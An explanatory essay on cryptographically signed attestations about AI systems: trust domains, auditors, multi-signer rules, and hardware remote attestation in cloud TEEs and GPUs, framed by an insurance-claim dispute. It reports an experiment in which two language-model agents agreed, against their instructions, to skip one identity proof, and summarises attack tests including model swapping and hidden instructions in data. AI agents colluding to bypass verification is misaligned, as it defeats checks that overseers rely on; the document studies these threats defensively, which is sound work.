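# Cryptographically Signed Attestations about AI Systems: Trust Domains, Accredited Auditors and Cloud Providers as Signers

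## Signed statements about AI systems and why anyone wants them

A signed attestation is a statement that a named subject has a stated property, digitally signed by the party vouching for it. For AI systems, the subject may be a model file, a training run or a single output. The statement may concern how a developer trained a model, what an auditor found in it, or which model produced a given answer. Anyone with the signer's public key can check, even years later and without contacting the signer, that the statement was signed with the matching private key and hasn't been altered since.

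An insurance dispute shows why signed statements are useful. An insurer receives a claim for water damage and passes the file to a language model that runs on a cloud provider's machines. The output recommends refusal, and the insurer refuses the claim. The policyholder sues, and eighteen months later a court asks which model produced the recommendation and whether anyone had audited that model. The people who might know work for the developer that trained the model, the cloud provider that runs it, the auditor (if there was one) and the insurer. The policyholder cannot access any of these organizations' systems.

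### What the court has today

The insurer can produce its logs, which typically record the time, the text sent, the text received and a model name for each request. But that name is only the one the insurer's software requested. Any record of which weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) then ran would be held by the provider. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) states that customers and outside auditors usually see a fixed interface, have to do their checks afterwards, and have no control over internal logging.

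Some sellers misstate which model they serve. A relay, an intermediary that forwards requests to a model, can advertise one model and silently serve another for some or all requests. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) cites measurements that found deceptive model claims on a meaningful scale among "shadow APIs", unofficial points of access to models. That evidence concerns intermediaries, not the large cloud providers, though the insurer's log would look the same in either case. The paper proposes a statistical test that compares a relay's responses with the known response pattern of the advertised model. The test can detect a relay that is substituting models now, but it cannot establish which model processed a particular claim file eighteen months ago.

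The nearest real case is in Minnesota. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth Group and naviHealth, a company it acquired, used a program called nH Predict to deny coverage for medical care, although the plan documents promised decisions by clinical staff and physicians. nH Predict is the insurer's own tool, not a hosted model. *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, an article in Becker's, quotes a company spokesperson as saying that the tool is a guide and does not make coverage determinations. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota left that dispute for a later stage in *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc.* (2026). The court did accept a written declaration from the defendants' side about which types of facility the tool serves, because the plaintiffs had no evidence to contradict it. It ordered the company to hand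 over documents on the tool's workings, development, approval and use, the names of the people who built it, and the records of the company's internal AI Review Board. It did not order the company to produce the source code, the data, the rules or the underlying medical guidelines.

Nearly all of this material comes from the defendant, though it may well prove enough, since courts routinely decide cases on documents and testimony. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) raises the same objection to logs that a customer can check only inside the vendor's systems, saying this arrangement "routes the question through the party being asked". It proposes instead a package of signed records that the customer exports and checks with an independent tool.

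### Where the idea came from

The call for AI developers to make statements that outsiders can check took shape in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020), a report published that April by several dozen researchers at companies, universities and research institutes. The report observed that developers had published many ethics principles, but that these were not binding and outsiders could rarely tell whether a developer followed them. It noted that airline passengers rely on the laws, institutions and technology around a manufacturer rather than on its publicity about safety. It therefore asked for "verifiable claims", which it defined as falsifiable statements whose likelihood of being true people can assess using evidence and arguments.

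It made ten recommendations, three of which lead directly to signed attestations: a task force on how to conduct and fund third-party audits, standards for audit trails in safety-critical uses of AI, and security features in the chips that run AI models. The others included red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave), sharing incident reports, and public funding for academic computing. Brundage and colleagues also warned that being able to verify claims would not be enough, because some important claims cannot be verified and developers' incentives would still need correcting from outside.

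By 2026, researchers were working on the court's question of which model had made the decision. In May, how to prove which version of a model is running received considerable attention at a workshop hosted by the research organisations FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety. According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), the problem looks tractable with current methods, and a solution would let an auditor or user tell whether the running model is the one that third parties evaluated or a modified version to which the results no longer apply. It would also help developers detect tampering by insiders. Anthropic has publicly committed to building a prototype that signs model outputs so that others can attribute them to a specific set of weights.

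### The form of a claim

The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry project under the standards body OASIS, uses a common form for attestations, "subject X has property P, as attested by A." Its *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) sorts claims about models into three categories. The digest in the first row below, also called a hash, is a short fingerprint of a file.

| Category | Form | Example in the insurer's case |
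|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Model X has this digest, as attested by A | The developer signs the hash of the model file it released |
| Provenance | Process P made model X from inputs I, as attested by A | The developer signs a statement that it trained X from a named base model on a named set of past insurance claims |
| General property | Model X has property P, as attested by A | An auditor signs a statement that X reached a certain score on a benchmark of sample claims |

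Integrity and provenance claims come from ordinary software, where companies have long signed their releases. The Coalition for Secure AI added general properties because a buyer who knows a model's files and ingredients still knows little about its behaviour. The same form fits other subjects, such as datasets. When X is an output, it covers the court's first question, with the cloud provider attesting that this refusal came from the model with this hash.

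The words "as attested by A" matter in every row because without them, nobody would be accountable for the claim about the model.

### How a checker works through an attestation

Suppose the court's technical expert receives a model file and an attestation, signed by auditor A, that the model with hash 4be1… passed audit procedure P on 3 March.

Signing depends on a key pair, two mathematically linked values. The signer keeps the private key secret and gives out the public key. A signing function takes the private key and a message m, which can be any string of bytes, and returns a signature s. A checking function takes the public key, m and s, and returns yes or no. If anyone changes a single bit of m, the answer is no. This assumes that certain mathematical problems are hard enough that nobody can feasibly produce a valid s without the private key.

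The expert first finds out whose public key it is, usually from a certificate. This is a short statement, signed by a certificate authority, that the key belongs to auditor A. A higher authority may have certified that authority's key, and so on up to a root key that the expert already has on file and accepts without further proof. The expert starts from the root and uses each key to check the certificate below it. The expert also checks for expired certificates and withdrawn keys. Which root keys to accept is a matter of policy.

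Next, the expert checks the signature by running the checking function with A's public key over the exact bytes of the statement. This causes some trouble in practice, because two programs can write the same data with its fields in a different order and so produce different bytes. To avoid this, the prototype in *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026), which signs records of AI outputs, sorts the fields into a fixed order before signing.

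Finally, the expert computes the hash of their copy of the file and compares it with the one in the statement. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any length into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Changing any part of the file changes the hash, and nobody knows a feasible way to construct two files with the same hash. Large models consist of many files, so the developer commonly signs a manifest, which lists one hash per file, and every file the expert checks must match its entry.

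If the certificate chain is broken, the expert does not know who signed the statement. If the signature is invalid, somebody altered the statement or signed it with a different key. If the hash does not match, the statement is genuine but is about a different file, as would happen if the auditor had examined version 3 and the provider had been running version 4.

### What a valid signature establishes

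If every check succeeds, the expert knows that A's private key signed these bytes and that the bytes refer to this file, but the mathematics proves nothing more. According to *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026), a valid signature on a record of software work shows that a configured signer produced the payload and that nobody has changed it since, but does not show whether its claims are true or whether it includes every relevant fact.

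The signature will verify even if the auditor ran the tests badly or not at all. Signing also does not guarantee performance, fairness or robustness, according to the Coalition for Secure AI, and a developer can correctly sign a dangerous model.

Omission is easier to overlook. If the insurer hands over forty signed records and all forty verify, the court still cannot tell whether a forty-first was left out. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* reports this mistake in its own system, which treated a run of individually valid records as the complete record and had to be fixed. A may also never have signed at all. A thief with A's private key can produce signatures that no checker can tell from A's own, and a recipient who relies on the signature alone cannot detect this, as transparency.dev's *How to design a verifiable system* points out.

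The signature does establish who is responsible for a statement. The Coalition for Secure AI builds on this when it recommends the claimant model, a scheme for working out who relies on a claim and who could catch a false one. Trillian's *Claimant Model*, written for a project that builds tamper-evident logs, defines four roles. A claimant makes a claim in a signed statement. A believer takes an action that it would not have taken had the claim been false. A verifier tests whether the claim is true, and an arbiter acts on false claims, for instance by removing the claimant from the list of accepted signers. The claim must be falsifiable, and a reader must be able to derive it from the statement alone. "This model scored 94% on test set T on 3 March" meets these requirements, but "This model is safe" does not.

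One statement often contains several claims, which different people may need to test. Google TrustFabric's *A guide to applying the Claimant Model* uses the example of a fictional phone maker that signs its software updates. Only the company can say whether a given hash belongs to a genuine release. Anyone can check that no version number appears twice, but a security firm has to check the claim that the update contains no known weakness. The same is true of the audit certificate in the insurer's case. Anyone with the model file can test the hash, but only another competent auditor with access to the model can test the audit result.

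How much checking to demand before acting on a claim depends on the stakes. Trillian describes a believer who acts at once and lets others check the claim afterwards, and a more cautious one who waits until somebody has verified it. An insurer that handles thousands of files a day will probably act at once, while a court has time to wait. If the claim proves false, believers stop trusting the claimant, but that does little for a policyholder whom the insurer has already refused to pay.

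### Claims, measurements and proofs

An auditor's certificate is a claim whose truth depends on the auditor's honesty and competence. Some signed statements require less trust in a person. Certain processors can hash the software they load and sign the result with a key inside the chip. The signed hash is a measurement, and the relying party has to trust the chip's design, its manufacturer and the safekeeping of its keys. This measurement is much narrower than the auditor's claim, because it shows which software the machine loaded but not whether that software treats policyholders fairly.

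A mathematical proof removes the need to rely on the signer's word. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) starts from the suspicion that an organisation runs a different program from the one it claims to run, and writes the property to be proved as Output = Program(Input). Cryptographic methods can produce a proof of that equation which anyone can check, and which a cheat could forge only with negligible probability under standard assumptions. For the insurer, the proof would show that a particular model, given a particular claim file, returned this refusal.

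The proof shows only that the equation holds. Allen and colleagues give the example of a program that fetches a weather report from a website. Trusted computing can establish that the report came from that site, but not that it rained. In the same way, even a perfect proof about the refusal would not show that the claim file was accurate or that the model was good at assessing water damage. Similarly, Brundage and colleagues in 2020 distinguished verifiable claims, which evidence makes more or less likely, from formal verification, which seeks certainty about a technical statement under given assumptions. A claim that someone audited the model competently is a verifiable claim in their sense.

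### Signer, verifier and relying party

The standard vocabulary for the parties comes from RFC 9334, a document of the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body that sets the internet's technical standards. The document is informational and not itself a standard. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, wrote it for machines that report on their own state. An attester, typically a device, produces evidence about itself. A verifier compares the evidence with a policy and with known good values, and issues a result. The relying party uses the result to make a decision. Attester and verifier ordinarily both sign what they produce, so both are signers, and each answers only for its own part. (In the claimant model, "verifier" means whoever tests the truth of a claim, which can be a much larger job.)

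The evidence can reach a verifier in two ways. In the passport model, the attester sends its evidence to a verifier, receives a result and shows that result to anyone who asks. In the background-check model, the attester gives its evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to a verifier. This matters to the court because the model affects who is likely to choose the verifier. A cloud provider that presents a finished result has already chosen one, but if the insurer has kept the raw evidence, the court can send it to a verifier of its own choice.

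Either way, the court must accept somebody's key. Birkholz and colleagues distinguish trustworthiness, a quality of the other system, from trust, a choice the relying party makes. The relying party acts on that choice by storing a trust anchor, which is a public key plus data limiting the kinds of information on which the key's owner counts as an authority. A court could thus store an auditor's key for statements about audits and still reject a statement signed with the same key about which model the cloud provider was running.

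## Trust domains: deciding whose signature counts

A court that stores one auditor's key, for audit statements only, has made a decision about one signer. Most relying parties meet too many signers to decide on each separately, so they adopt rules that they share with others. A trust domain is a set of parties who accept the same root keys and the same rules on who may sign which kind of statement. Describing one takes four parts:

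- the root keys that members accept without further proof
- the rules for naming signers and subjects, so that "auditor A" and "model X" refer to the same firm and the same file for every member
- the policy on who may sign which kind of claim
- the rules on when keys and statements expire, and how somebody can withdraw them sooner

Suppose a country's insurers and courts set up a trust domain for disputes about automated claims handling. They might accept two root keys, one held by a body that approves auditors and one held by a maker of server chips. They would identify companies by registration number and models by hash. Auditors could sign only audit results, and cloud providers only statements about which model ran. Audit certificates would last a year, and members would check daily for withdrawn ones.

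In the water-damage case, the court could then reject a statement even though its signature verifies. The certificate chain might end in an unknown root, the statement might give a product name where the rules require a hash, the cloud provider might have signed an audit result, or the certificate might have lapsed. The court is checking eighteen months after the refusal, when many of the keys will have expired routinely, so it needs to know whether they were valid on the day of signing. For that, somebody must have kept the old lists, and the court needs a reliable date for the signature.

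The phrase "trust domain" has two other common meanings. SPIFFE, an open standard for giving running programs signed identities, uses it for a set of names and the authority that issues identities under them. A SPIFFE domain has all four parts, but its policy covers little beyond the identity of each program. Intel uses the phrase for a single virtual machine that its processors isolate from the computer's operator. A court or customer may or may not accept that machine's signed reports.

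Membership in a trust domain also depends on the claim. *Utility-based Decision-making in Distributed Systems Modelling* (Anderson, Collinson and Pym, 2013) defines a trust domain in terms of an agent, a property that the agent requires, and a limit on the cost it will bear. The domain consists of the surroundings in which the agent can act within that limit and end in a state that has the property. In the paper's example, a banker wants to share data while the bank keeps a good credit rating. The banker's domain includes a lawyer and a client but excludes an attacker. A different property would give a different domain.

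### Three domains already in use

| Part | Web browser | EU trusted lists | SPIFFE domain inside a company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root keys | Certificate authorities approved by the maker of the browser or operating system | Providers on each member state's list, with a common list that links the national ones | The company's own keys, published in a file called a bundle |
| Names | Internet domain names | Legal names of people and organisations, with registration numbers where they exist | A domain name the company picks, then a path for each program |
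| Who may sign what | An authority may certify that a key belongs to whoever controls a domain name | A provider may offer only the services for which the state has listed it | The company's authority may certify the company's own programs |
| Expiry and revocation | Certificates last for months, and the browser maker can drop an authority | The national supervisor can withdraw a provider's status, and the list keeps the earlier entries | The company removes a key from the bundle, and others notice at their next refresh |

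The browser's list is the trust domain that most people use, usually without knowing it. Its policy is narrow. *Beyond DNS* (Raskar, Chari and colleagues, 2025), a proposal for a directory of AI agents, points out that a website certificate proves control of a domain name but does not vouch for the code or behaviour of an AI agent at that address. The policy is broad about who may sign, since any approved authority can generally certify any domain name. The insurer's website therefore depends on authorities the insurer has never dealt with, and some authorities have issued false certificates.

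The European lists come from the eIDAS regulation of 2014, which gives certain electronic signatures the legal effect of handwritten ones throughout the EU. An organisation can use an electronic seal, which works like a signature but names a company. If the auditor in the insurer's case had sealed its certificate through a listed provider, a court in any member state could establish which company had sealed it, but the list would not show whether that company audits language models well. *AI Agents with Decentralized Identifiers and Verifiable Credentials* (Rodriguez Garzon, Vaziry and colleagues, 2025) suggests adapting eIDAS to AI agents that act for people and companies, because it already provides a legal framework for choosing, monitoring and publishing trusted issuers. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) describes the revised regulation, eIDAS 2.0, as centred on digital wallets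 for citizens.

Inside a company, a SPIFFE domain lets one program verify another's identity. The insurer's claims software can require a signed identity from the program that reads uploaded documents before sending it a file. The speed of revocation depends on how often members fetch the SPIFFE bundle. The standard recommends a short default interval, such as five minutes, but its worked example suggests a refresh every 28 days. At that setting, members could keep accepting a stolen root key for four weeks after the company removed it. A company can revoke all its keys together by publishing an empty bundle.

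### How a statement crosses from one domain to another

Suppose the auditor works abroad and its certificate chain ends in a root key that the court does not hold. The court could still verify the auditor's signature in several ways.

In cross-signing, an authority that the court already accepts signs the foreign authority's certificate. The court's software can then follow the chain from the auditor through the foreign authority to a root the court accepts. This is convenient because the court doesn't have to change anything, but it is also somewhat dangerous because the software will now accept whatever the foreign authority certifies, unless the cross-signed certificate limits the names or purposes it covers.

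In federation, two domains exchange their public keys, and each keeps the other's keys in a separate file. The receiver checks an identity only against the keys of the domain that the identity names. Under SPIFFE's rules, the receiver must know in advance where to fetch the other domain's bundle of keys and how to authenticate that location. It must also know in advance which domain name the keys belong to, because the bundle does not contain the name. The rules forbid merging bundles. If the court combined the domestic and foreign keys, the foreign authority could issue a certificate in the name of a domestic auditor, and the court's software would find a valid chain to one of the combined keys.

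In this form of federation, somebody has to set up each relationship by hand. *WIMSE Trust Domain Discovery* (Schwenkschuster and Rosomakho, 2026), a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force in July, proposes a way to find the keys of a domain that the relying party has not dealt with before. The software takes the domain name from the credential, fetches a document from a fixed place on that domain's website and follows it to the keys. Finding the keys shows that whoever controls the name published them, but the relying party must still decide whether to accept that domain and for what (one heading in the draft reads "Discovery Is Not Trust"). A related draft, *Workload Identifier* (Rosomakho and Salowey, 2026), advises relying parties to keep a list of the domains they trust, where appropriate.

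Mutual recognition relies on rules rather than keys. Two authorities agree to treat each other's approved signers as equal to their own, as EU member states must do for signatures made through listed providers. This works only if both sides mean the same thing by a statement. SPIFFE gives the example of two domains that both use an attribute called "role", where an "admin" in one has no special standing in the other. Audit results have the same problem on a larger scale, since "passed" might mean a month of testing in one country and a review of the developer's paperwork in another. An agreement between two domains on what a word means also does not extend to a third domain that uses the same word.

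Lastly, a relying party can demand signatures from several signers, preferably in different domains, and act only if they agree.

### How much a second signer helps

Suppose the court's domain accepts twenty auditors and one signature is enough. A developer whose model fails the standard takes it to all twenty. Let p be the probability that a given auditor wrongly signs, and assume for now that the auditors err independently. With n auditors, all of them get it right with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one errs is

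1 − (1 − p)^n.

For p = 1%, this is about 18% with n = 20 auditors and 63% with 100. Each added auditor weakens the domain against false claims, even if the new auditor is as careful as the others.

If the court names two auditors in advance and requires both to sign the same claim, a false claim gets through only when both err. The probability is p², or one in 10,000. A rule that accepts any two of the twenty is a good deal weaker, because the developer can now succeed with any of 190 pairs. In general, when any k of n signatures suffice, the chance that a false claim collects enough of them is the sum, for j from k to n, of

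C(n, j) p^j (1 − p)^(n − j),

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j signers from n. Two of twenty gives 1.7%, and three of twenty gives 0.1%.

A domain can also limit what each signer may vouch for. If each of twenty authorities may certify only names within its own organisation, only one authority can issue a false certificate for a particular name. The chance of such a certificate falls from 18% back to 1%, without requiring a second signature.

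These figures assume that the signers are independent, but real signers may not be. Two auditors might use the same set of test questions, or two cloud providers might rely on the same flawed chip. The court might also have obtained both signers' keys through the same public certificate authority. Schwenkschuster and Rosomakho warn that anyone who fraudulently obtains a website certificate for a domain name can publish their own keys there and impersonate every program in the domain. If one authority issued such certificates for both signers' domain names, an impostor could satisfy a rule that requires both signatures.

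Let c be the probability that a shared fault makes both auditors sign a false claim, and let q be the probability that each errs independently when there is no shared fault. Each auditor's total error rate stays at 1% if c + (1 − c)q = 1%. Both then sign the false claim with probability c + (1 − c)q².

| Share of each auditor's errors that comes from the shared fault | Both sign the false claim | Improvement over one auditor |
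|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01% | 100 times |
| A tenth | 0.11% | 9 times |
| Half | 0.50% | 2 times |
| All | 1% | None |

A third auditor adds very little when the auditors share a fault. If a tenth of errors are shared, requiring three signatures instead of two lowers the chance that all the signers are wrong only from 0.108% to 0.100%, because adding signers cannot bring it below the rate of shared errors, c. Paying for a second auditor that uses different tests probably makes more sense than paying for a third that uses the same ones.

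Requiring more signatures also blocks more true claims. If each auditor fails to sign 5% of true claims, because of delay or excessive caution, a rule requiring two signatures blocks nearly 10% of them.

### Three designs for AI agents

AI agents, which take actions and call on other software, make these choices more pressing because they constantly deal with unfamiliar parties. The insurer's agent might ask a repair firm's agent for an estimate without any person having arranged it. Otsuka and colleagues find that the receiving side typically has no prior reason to trust whoever issued the requesting agent's identity. The two sides also lack a shared vocabulary for the requesting agent's permissions, and the receiving side cannot check the chain of people and agents who supposedly passed those permissions on. Commercial products that issue and check agent identities make this harder because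 they use incompatible formats and root keys.

Raskar and colleagues' design, NANDA, starts with a small index whose entries point to longer documents called AgentFacts. These list an agent's abilities, addresses and audit results, with signatures from the parties that vouch for them. Issuers belong to "trust zones", which may cover a company, an industry or a region. Each zone sets its own rules on who may issue what and how to revoke it, and zones connect by cross-signing, federation agreements or links between registries. Each relying party chooses its own policy, such as accepting only listed issuers or requiring at least two independent audits.

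That last option is the two-signer rule, and its value depends on how independent the signers are. Software can easily count two signatures, but it needs more information to tell whether both auditors ran the same tests. The paper's sample document has a related weakness, because in it Salesforce certifies its own translation agent. A careful relying party could notice this and reject the certification. The paper sets a target of revocation within a second but does not report measurements of it, and it leaves open who should have the authority to issue credentials on an agent's behalf.

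Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues give each agent an identifier that it controls itself. The matching public key sits on a distributed ledger, a shared record that several organisations run jointly. Other parties issue signed credentials about the agent, which it presents when it meets an unfamiliar party. Everyone must trust the ledger to show the right key for each identifier, and whoever receives a credential must also trust the organisation that issued it. The ledger links keys to identifiers but doesn't establish which issuers are trustworthy, and the researchers acknowledge that they leave open who designates those issuers.

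They also built a prototype with two domains and let language models run the whole exchange of credentials. The models sometimes misspelled or dropped fields in a credential, which made its signature invalid. With GPT-4.1, the exchange between domains nearly always succeeded, but one of the two procedures inside a domain often failed. There were only ten runs per model. In one run, two agents agreed, against their instructions, that only one of them needed to prove its identity. The researchers plan to move the routing of credentials into ordinary code, which seems right because checking a signature requires no judgement.

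*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) gives each organisation its own certificate authority, with no common root above them. Partners exchange public keys, and each authority may certify only its own organisation's agents. All checks run in ordinary code outside the language model. A checkpoint tests each request for a valid key, an acceptable certificate and an approved configuration (the model, its tools and its standing instructions). It then checks each database read or write against a policy and keeps a signed log.

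The experiment simulated a federation of eight organisations, two of which took part in the attack tests. Nguyen and Husain tried fourteen attacks, each in five wordings, three times on each of five language models. They added the checks one layer at a time, and a panel of five language models judged whether each attack had failed.

| Attack | Stopped with no checks | Stopped with all blocking checks |
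|---|---|---|
| Somebody swaps the approved model for another | 0% | 100% |
| The certificate comes from an authority outside the federation | 53% | 100% |
| An authority vouches for an organisation that is not its own | 75% | 100% |
| A partner that the others have revoked sends harmful content | 37% | 100% |
| One organisation tells another to change its records | 15% | 71% |
| Data contains hidden instructions for the agent | 51% | 52% |
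| All fourteen attacks | 43% | 84% |

The checks added about 174 microseconds per request, and ordinary tasks succeeded about as often as before (92% against 91%). The result for the swapped model is the most relevant to the insurer's case. The substitute did its job and behaved normally, so only the comparison with the approved model detected the swap.

The 84% figure has limited generality because it depends on which attacks were on the list, and many of them correspond one-to-one with a check. For example, a program that refuses expired certificates should stop every attack that uses one. For three attacks, Nguyen and Husain ran only the tests with no checks and with the deciding layer, and inferred the other results. On the other eleven, the share of attacks stopped rose from 40% to 80%. Four of the five judges were also models under test.

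The simulation also ran in a single process on one computer, so no signed report about an agent's configuration passed between organisations. Nguyen and Husain released software that lets a receiver check what the calling agent is running, but the results do not come from that software. The software also relies on reports from the caller's own machine, which a dishonest operator could falsify. In the prototype, the certificate's expiry date sat outside the signed data, so anyone able to alter the certificate could have extended its life. The experiment is good evidence that federated checks add little overhead and catch what their designers built them to catch, but much weaker evidence of how a federation of real organisations with conflicting interests would work.

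### One common root or many local ones

One argument for a common root is that two parties that accept it can check each other's statements without any earlier contact. With separate roots, n domains that all deal with one another need n(n − 1)/2 exchanges of keys. That is 28 exchanges for the eight organisations in Nguyen and Husain's simulation and 499,500 for a thousand. A common root can also set a single meaning for "audited" and give everyone one place to look for withdrawn certificates, whereas a federation has to notify every member of each withdrawal. Small relying parties probably gain the most. A policyholder's lawyer, for example, cannot investigate twenty foreign auditors, but could rely on a competent body that had already done so.

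Supporters of local roots worry that a thief who steals a common root's key can create believable signers anywhere. With a stolen local key, the thief can forge only that organisation's names, provided that everyone enforces the limits. SPIFFE advises against sharing a root key between domains because a programmer may forget to check the domain name, and the software will then accept identities from every domain under that root. A common root also raises political objections, because whoever runs it can shut out a competitor or come under pressure from a government. States that distrust each other may not accept any common root.

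Nguyen and Husain argue that the main security reason for a hierarchy is to restrict each authority to its own names, and that a direct check on names does this without a root. This seems correct for forged names, but somebody must still decide which organisations deserve admission. The operator of a common root can decide once for everybody, while each member of a federation has to decide for itself or copy someone else's decision.

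Whether relying parties should share one list of trusted signers or set their own rules depends on the kind of claim. Which company holds a key has the same answer for everyone, and official registers can usually settle it, so a common list works well. Whether to believe an auditor's judgement about an insurance-claims model is more open to dispute, and relying parties with different stakes may reasonably want different rules. The European lists already combine the two approaches, since each state keeps its own list and a common one links them. A court could use these lists to establish which company sealed the audit certificate, then apply its own policy on whether that company may vouch for a model that refuses insurance claims.

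## Hardware that signs a record of what it is running

The processor signs measurements of the software inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the processor that isolates a program from the machine's operator. In remote attestation, a distant party requests a signed report of these measurements and checks it. In the insurer's case, the report would come from the cloud provider's server, but the provider's staff should not be able to produce the signature themselves.

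Early TEEs such as Intel's SGX protect a single program, which developers have to write specially. The newer Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory, so the cloud provider's hypervisor, the software that runs many virtual machines on one server, can read only encrypted data. Gloria Z (2026) points out in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* that developers can run ordinary software in such a machine.

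### How the check works

Suppose the insurer wants its software to confirm that the virtual machine is running approved software before sending it a claim file.

The check relies on a secret that the maker put into the chip. The chip uses this secret to obtain a signing key, and the maker issues certificates that link the key to the maker's root.

When the virtual machine starts, the processor hashes the first software it loads and stores the result in a protected register. Each piece of software then hashes the next before starting it. To record many components in one register r, every step replaces

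r with H(r ‖ H(component)),

where H is the hash function and ‖ joins two strings. The final value, the measurement, depends on every component and on their order. A program that loads later can add to the register, but it cannot restore an earlier value to hide what ran before.

The insurer's software now sends a nonce, a random number it has never used before. The processor signs a report containing the measurement, the version of the chip's firmware (its built-in software) and the nonce. Without the nonce, the provider could save a report made while the machine was running approved software and present it after the software had changed.

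A verifier, which may be part of the insurer's own software, follows the certificates to the maker's root and checks that none has been revoked. It confirms the nonce, rejects firmware versions with known flaws, and compares the measurement with the published value for the approved software. *Attestation Capabilities of Trusted Execution Environments in the Wild*, by Christer and Rezabek, describes much the same exchange for SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP, although different parts of the chip do the signing.

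Somebody has to publish the correct values for the last comparison. Unmitigated Risk's *What Is Confidential Computing, What It Isn’t* argues that such values are largely missing for large, mixed fleets of machines. It cites an IDC survey in which 84% of IT leaders named checking attestations as their main obstacle to adoption. Apple has gone further than most with Private Cloud Compute, its service for AI requests that a phone cannot handle alone. According to Unmitigated Risk, Apple lists every production build in a transparency log, a public list that people can add to but cannot alter without detection. Users' devices connect only to servers whose measurements match the log.

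A mismatch can occur without tampering. NVIDIA warned customers that repairs to faulty memory in some of its chips changed the chips' measurements, which caused older drivers to reject healthy hardware.

By the time the insurer's case reaches court, it is too late for the court to send a nonce. Somebody must have requested a report around the time of the refusal and kept it, together with the nonce, the certificates and the values that were current then.

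### Tying the report to a connection

A valid report is of little use if the claim file then goes to a different machine. To link the two, the program inside the TEE creates a new key pair and keeps the private key to itself. It then computes

d = H(nonce ‖ public key)

and asks the processor to include d in the signed report. Both Intel and AMD provide a field for this purpose, which on TDX holds 64 bytes. The insurer's software receives the public key with the report, computes d again and compares the two values. If they match, the public key belongs to the measured program.

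The two sides can now use that key to agree on a session key, a temporary secret that encrypts the rest of the exchange. Someone who only copies the report cannot take part, because they don't have the private key. This assumes that the private key never leaves the TEE and that the session depends on it.

### Whose root key the verifier accepts

| System | What it protects | Owner of the root key | Whether the report identifies the operator |
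|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Nitro | A virtual machine, isolated by Amazon's hypervisor without memory encryption | Amazon | Yes, because only Amazon can issue one |
| Intel TDX | A virtual machine with encrypted memory | Intel | No |
| AMD SEV-SNP | A virtual machine with encrypted memory | AMD | Only if the provider uses a key that AMD issues to cloud companies |
| Nvidia confidential GPUs | Work on the graphics processor | Nvidia | No |

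Amazon's arrangement is the easiest to check because one chain of certificates covers both the software and the operator. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer at a blockchain company, calls it the cleanest model for anyone who already accepts having to trust the cloud provider. But a Nitro report is Amazon's own statement, so it isn't independent evidence in a dispute about whether Amazon ran the right model.

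On Intel TDX, the processor makes a report that only the same machine can check. An Intel program in a separate TEE on that machine verifies the report and adds a signature that anyone can check. Intel certifies the key used to authenticate this program. On AMD's chips, a small security processor signs the report directly. In both cases, as Gloria Z notes, anyone able to certify a false key could forge reports for any software without owning a chip.

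Cloud providers can also put their own software between the chip and the customer. According to the same essay on physical integrity, the measurement in an Intel report on Microsoft's Azure covers a layer of Microsoft software, and the customer's operating system appears only in a second set of records kept by that layer. Microsoft has published the layer's source code, but outsiders cannot confirm that the running copy was built from that code. At Google, the chip's report follows Intel's standard format, and Google signs the firmware it supplies but has not published the source.

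### Adding the graphics processor

Large language models run mostly on graphics processors (GPUs), which have their own memory that the main processor's TEE does not cover. Nvidia extended the protection to GPUs with its Hopper chips. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) finds that customers can switch it on without changing their AI applications, but that outside researchers have a hard time examining it because the design is closed.

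The GPU has its own identity key, which Nvidia certifies, and reports on its own firmware. To combine this report with the main processor's, the virtual machine runs a small boot program that is part of its measured software. The boot program requests the GPU's report, checks it against Nvidia's root and sets up an encrypted link. Nvidia's *Trusted Computing Solutions Release Notes* describe a shared buffer through which encrypted data passes between the GPU and a virtual machine on Intel or AMD hardware. Gloria Z describes a design by the company Tinfoil in which the boot program then adds the result of the check to the report that the main processor signs. The insurer can rely on that result because the measurement identifies the boot program that did the check.

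A relying party can also check both reports itself. The security firm CENSUS tested this combination in *Challenging the Boundaries of CC*, on Google's cloud with Intel processors and Nvidia H100 GPUs, using verification services from Intel and Nvidia. Intel and Nvidia vouch for different parts of the machine, so a failure at either company can make the combined result wrong, and the two signatures don't provide the safety of two auditors who examine the same model. A model too large for one GPU needs the same check on each GPU that holds part of it.

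### Releasing weights only to approved machines

A developer can use remote attestation to protect its model weights. It sends a customer the encrypted weights, and a separate service called a key broker releases the decryption key only to a machine that passes the attestation check.

OPAQUE, a company that sells confidential computing, published a draft open standard for this in September 2026, the Weight Custody Manifest. The manifest is a file that identifies the weights and lists the approved measurements and the hardware evidence required. The developer signs it, and so does the custodian, the party that runs the key broker. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, describes how a request proceeds:

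1. The customer's machine asks the broker for a single-use nonce.
2. The machine creates a temporary key pair and returns a report that covers the nonce, its software and the temporary public key. If the manifest requires a GPU, the evidence includes a GPU report.
3. The broker checks the certificates, signatures, revocation lists and nonce, and compares the measurement with the manifest.
4. If everything matches, the broker encrypts the decryption key so that only the machine with the temporary private key can read it.

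The broker must already know which manifest to apply. Otherwise a customer could write a more lenient manifest, sign it with its own keys and submit it with the request.

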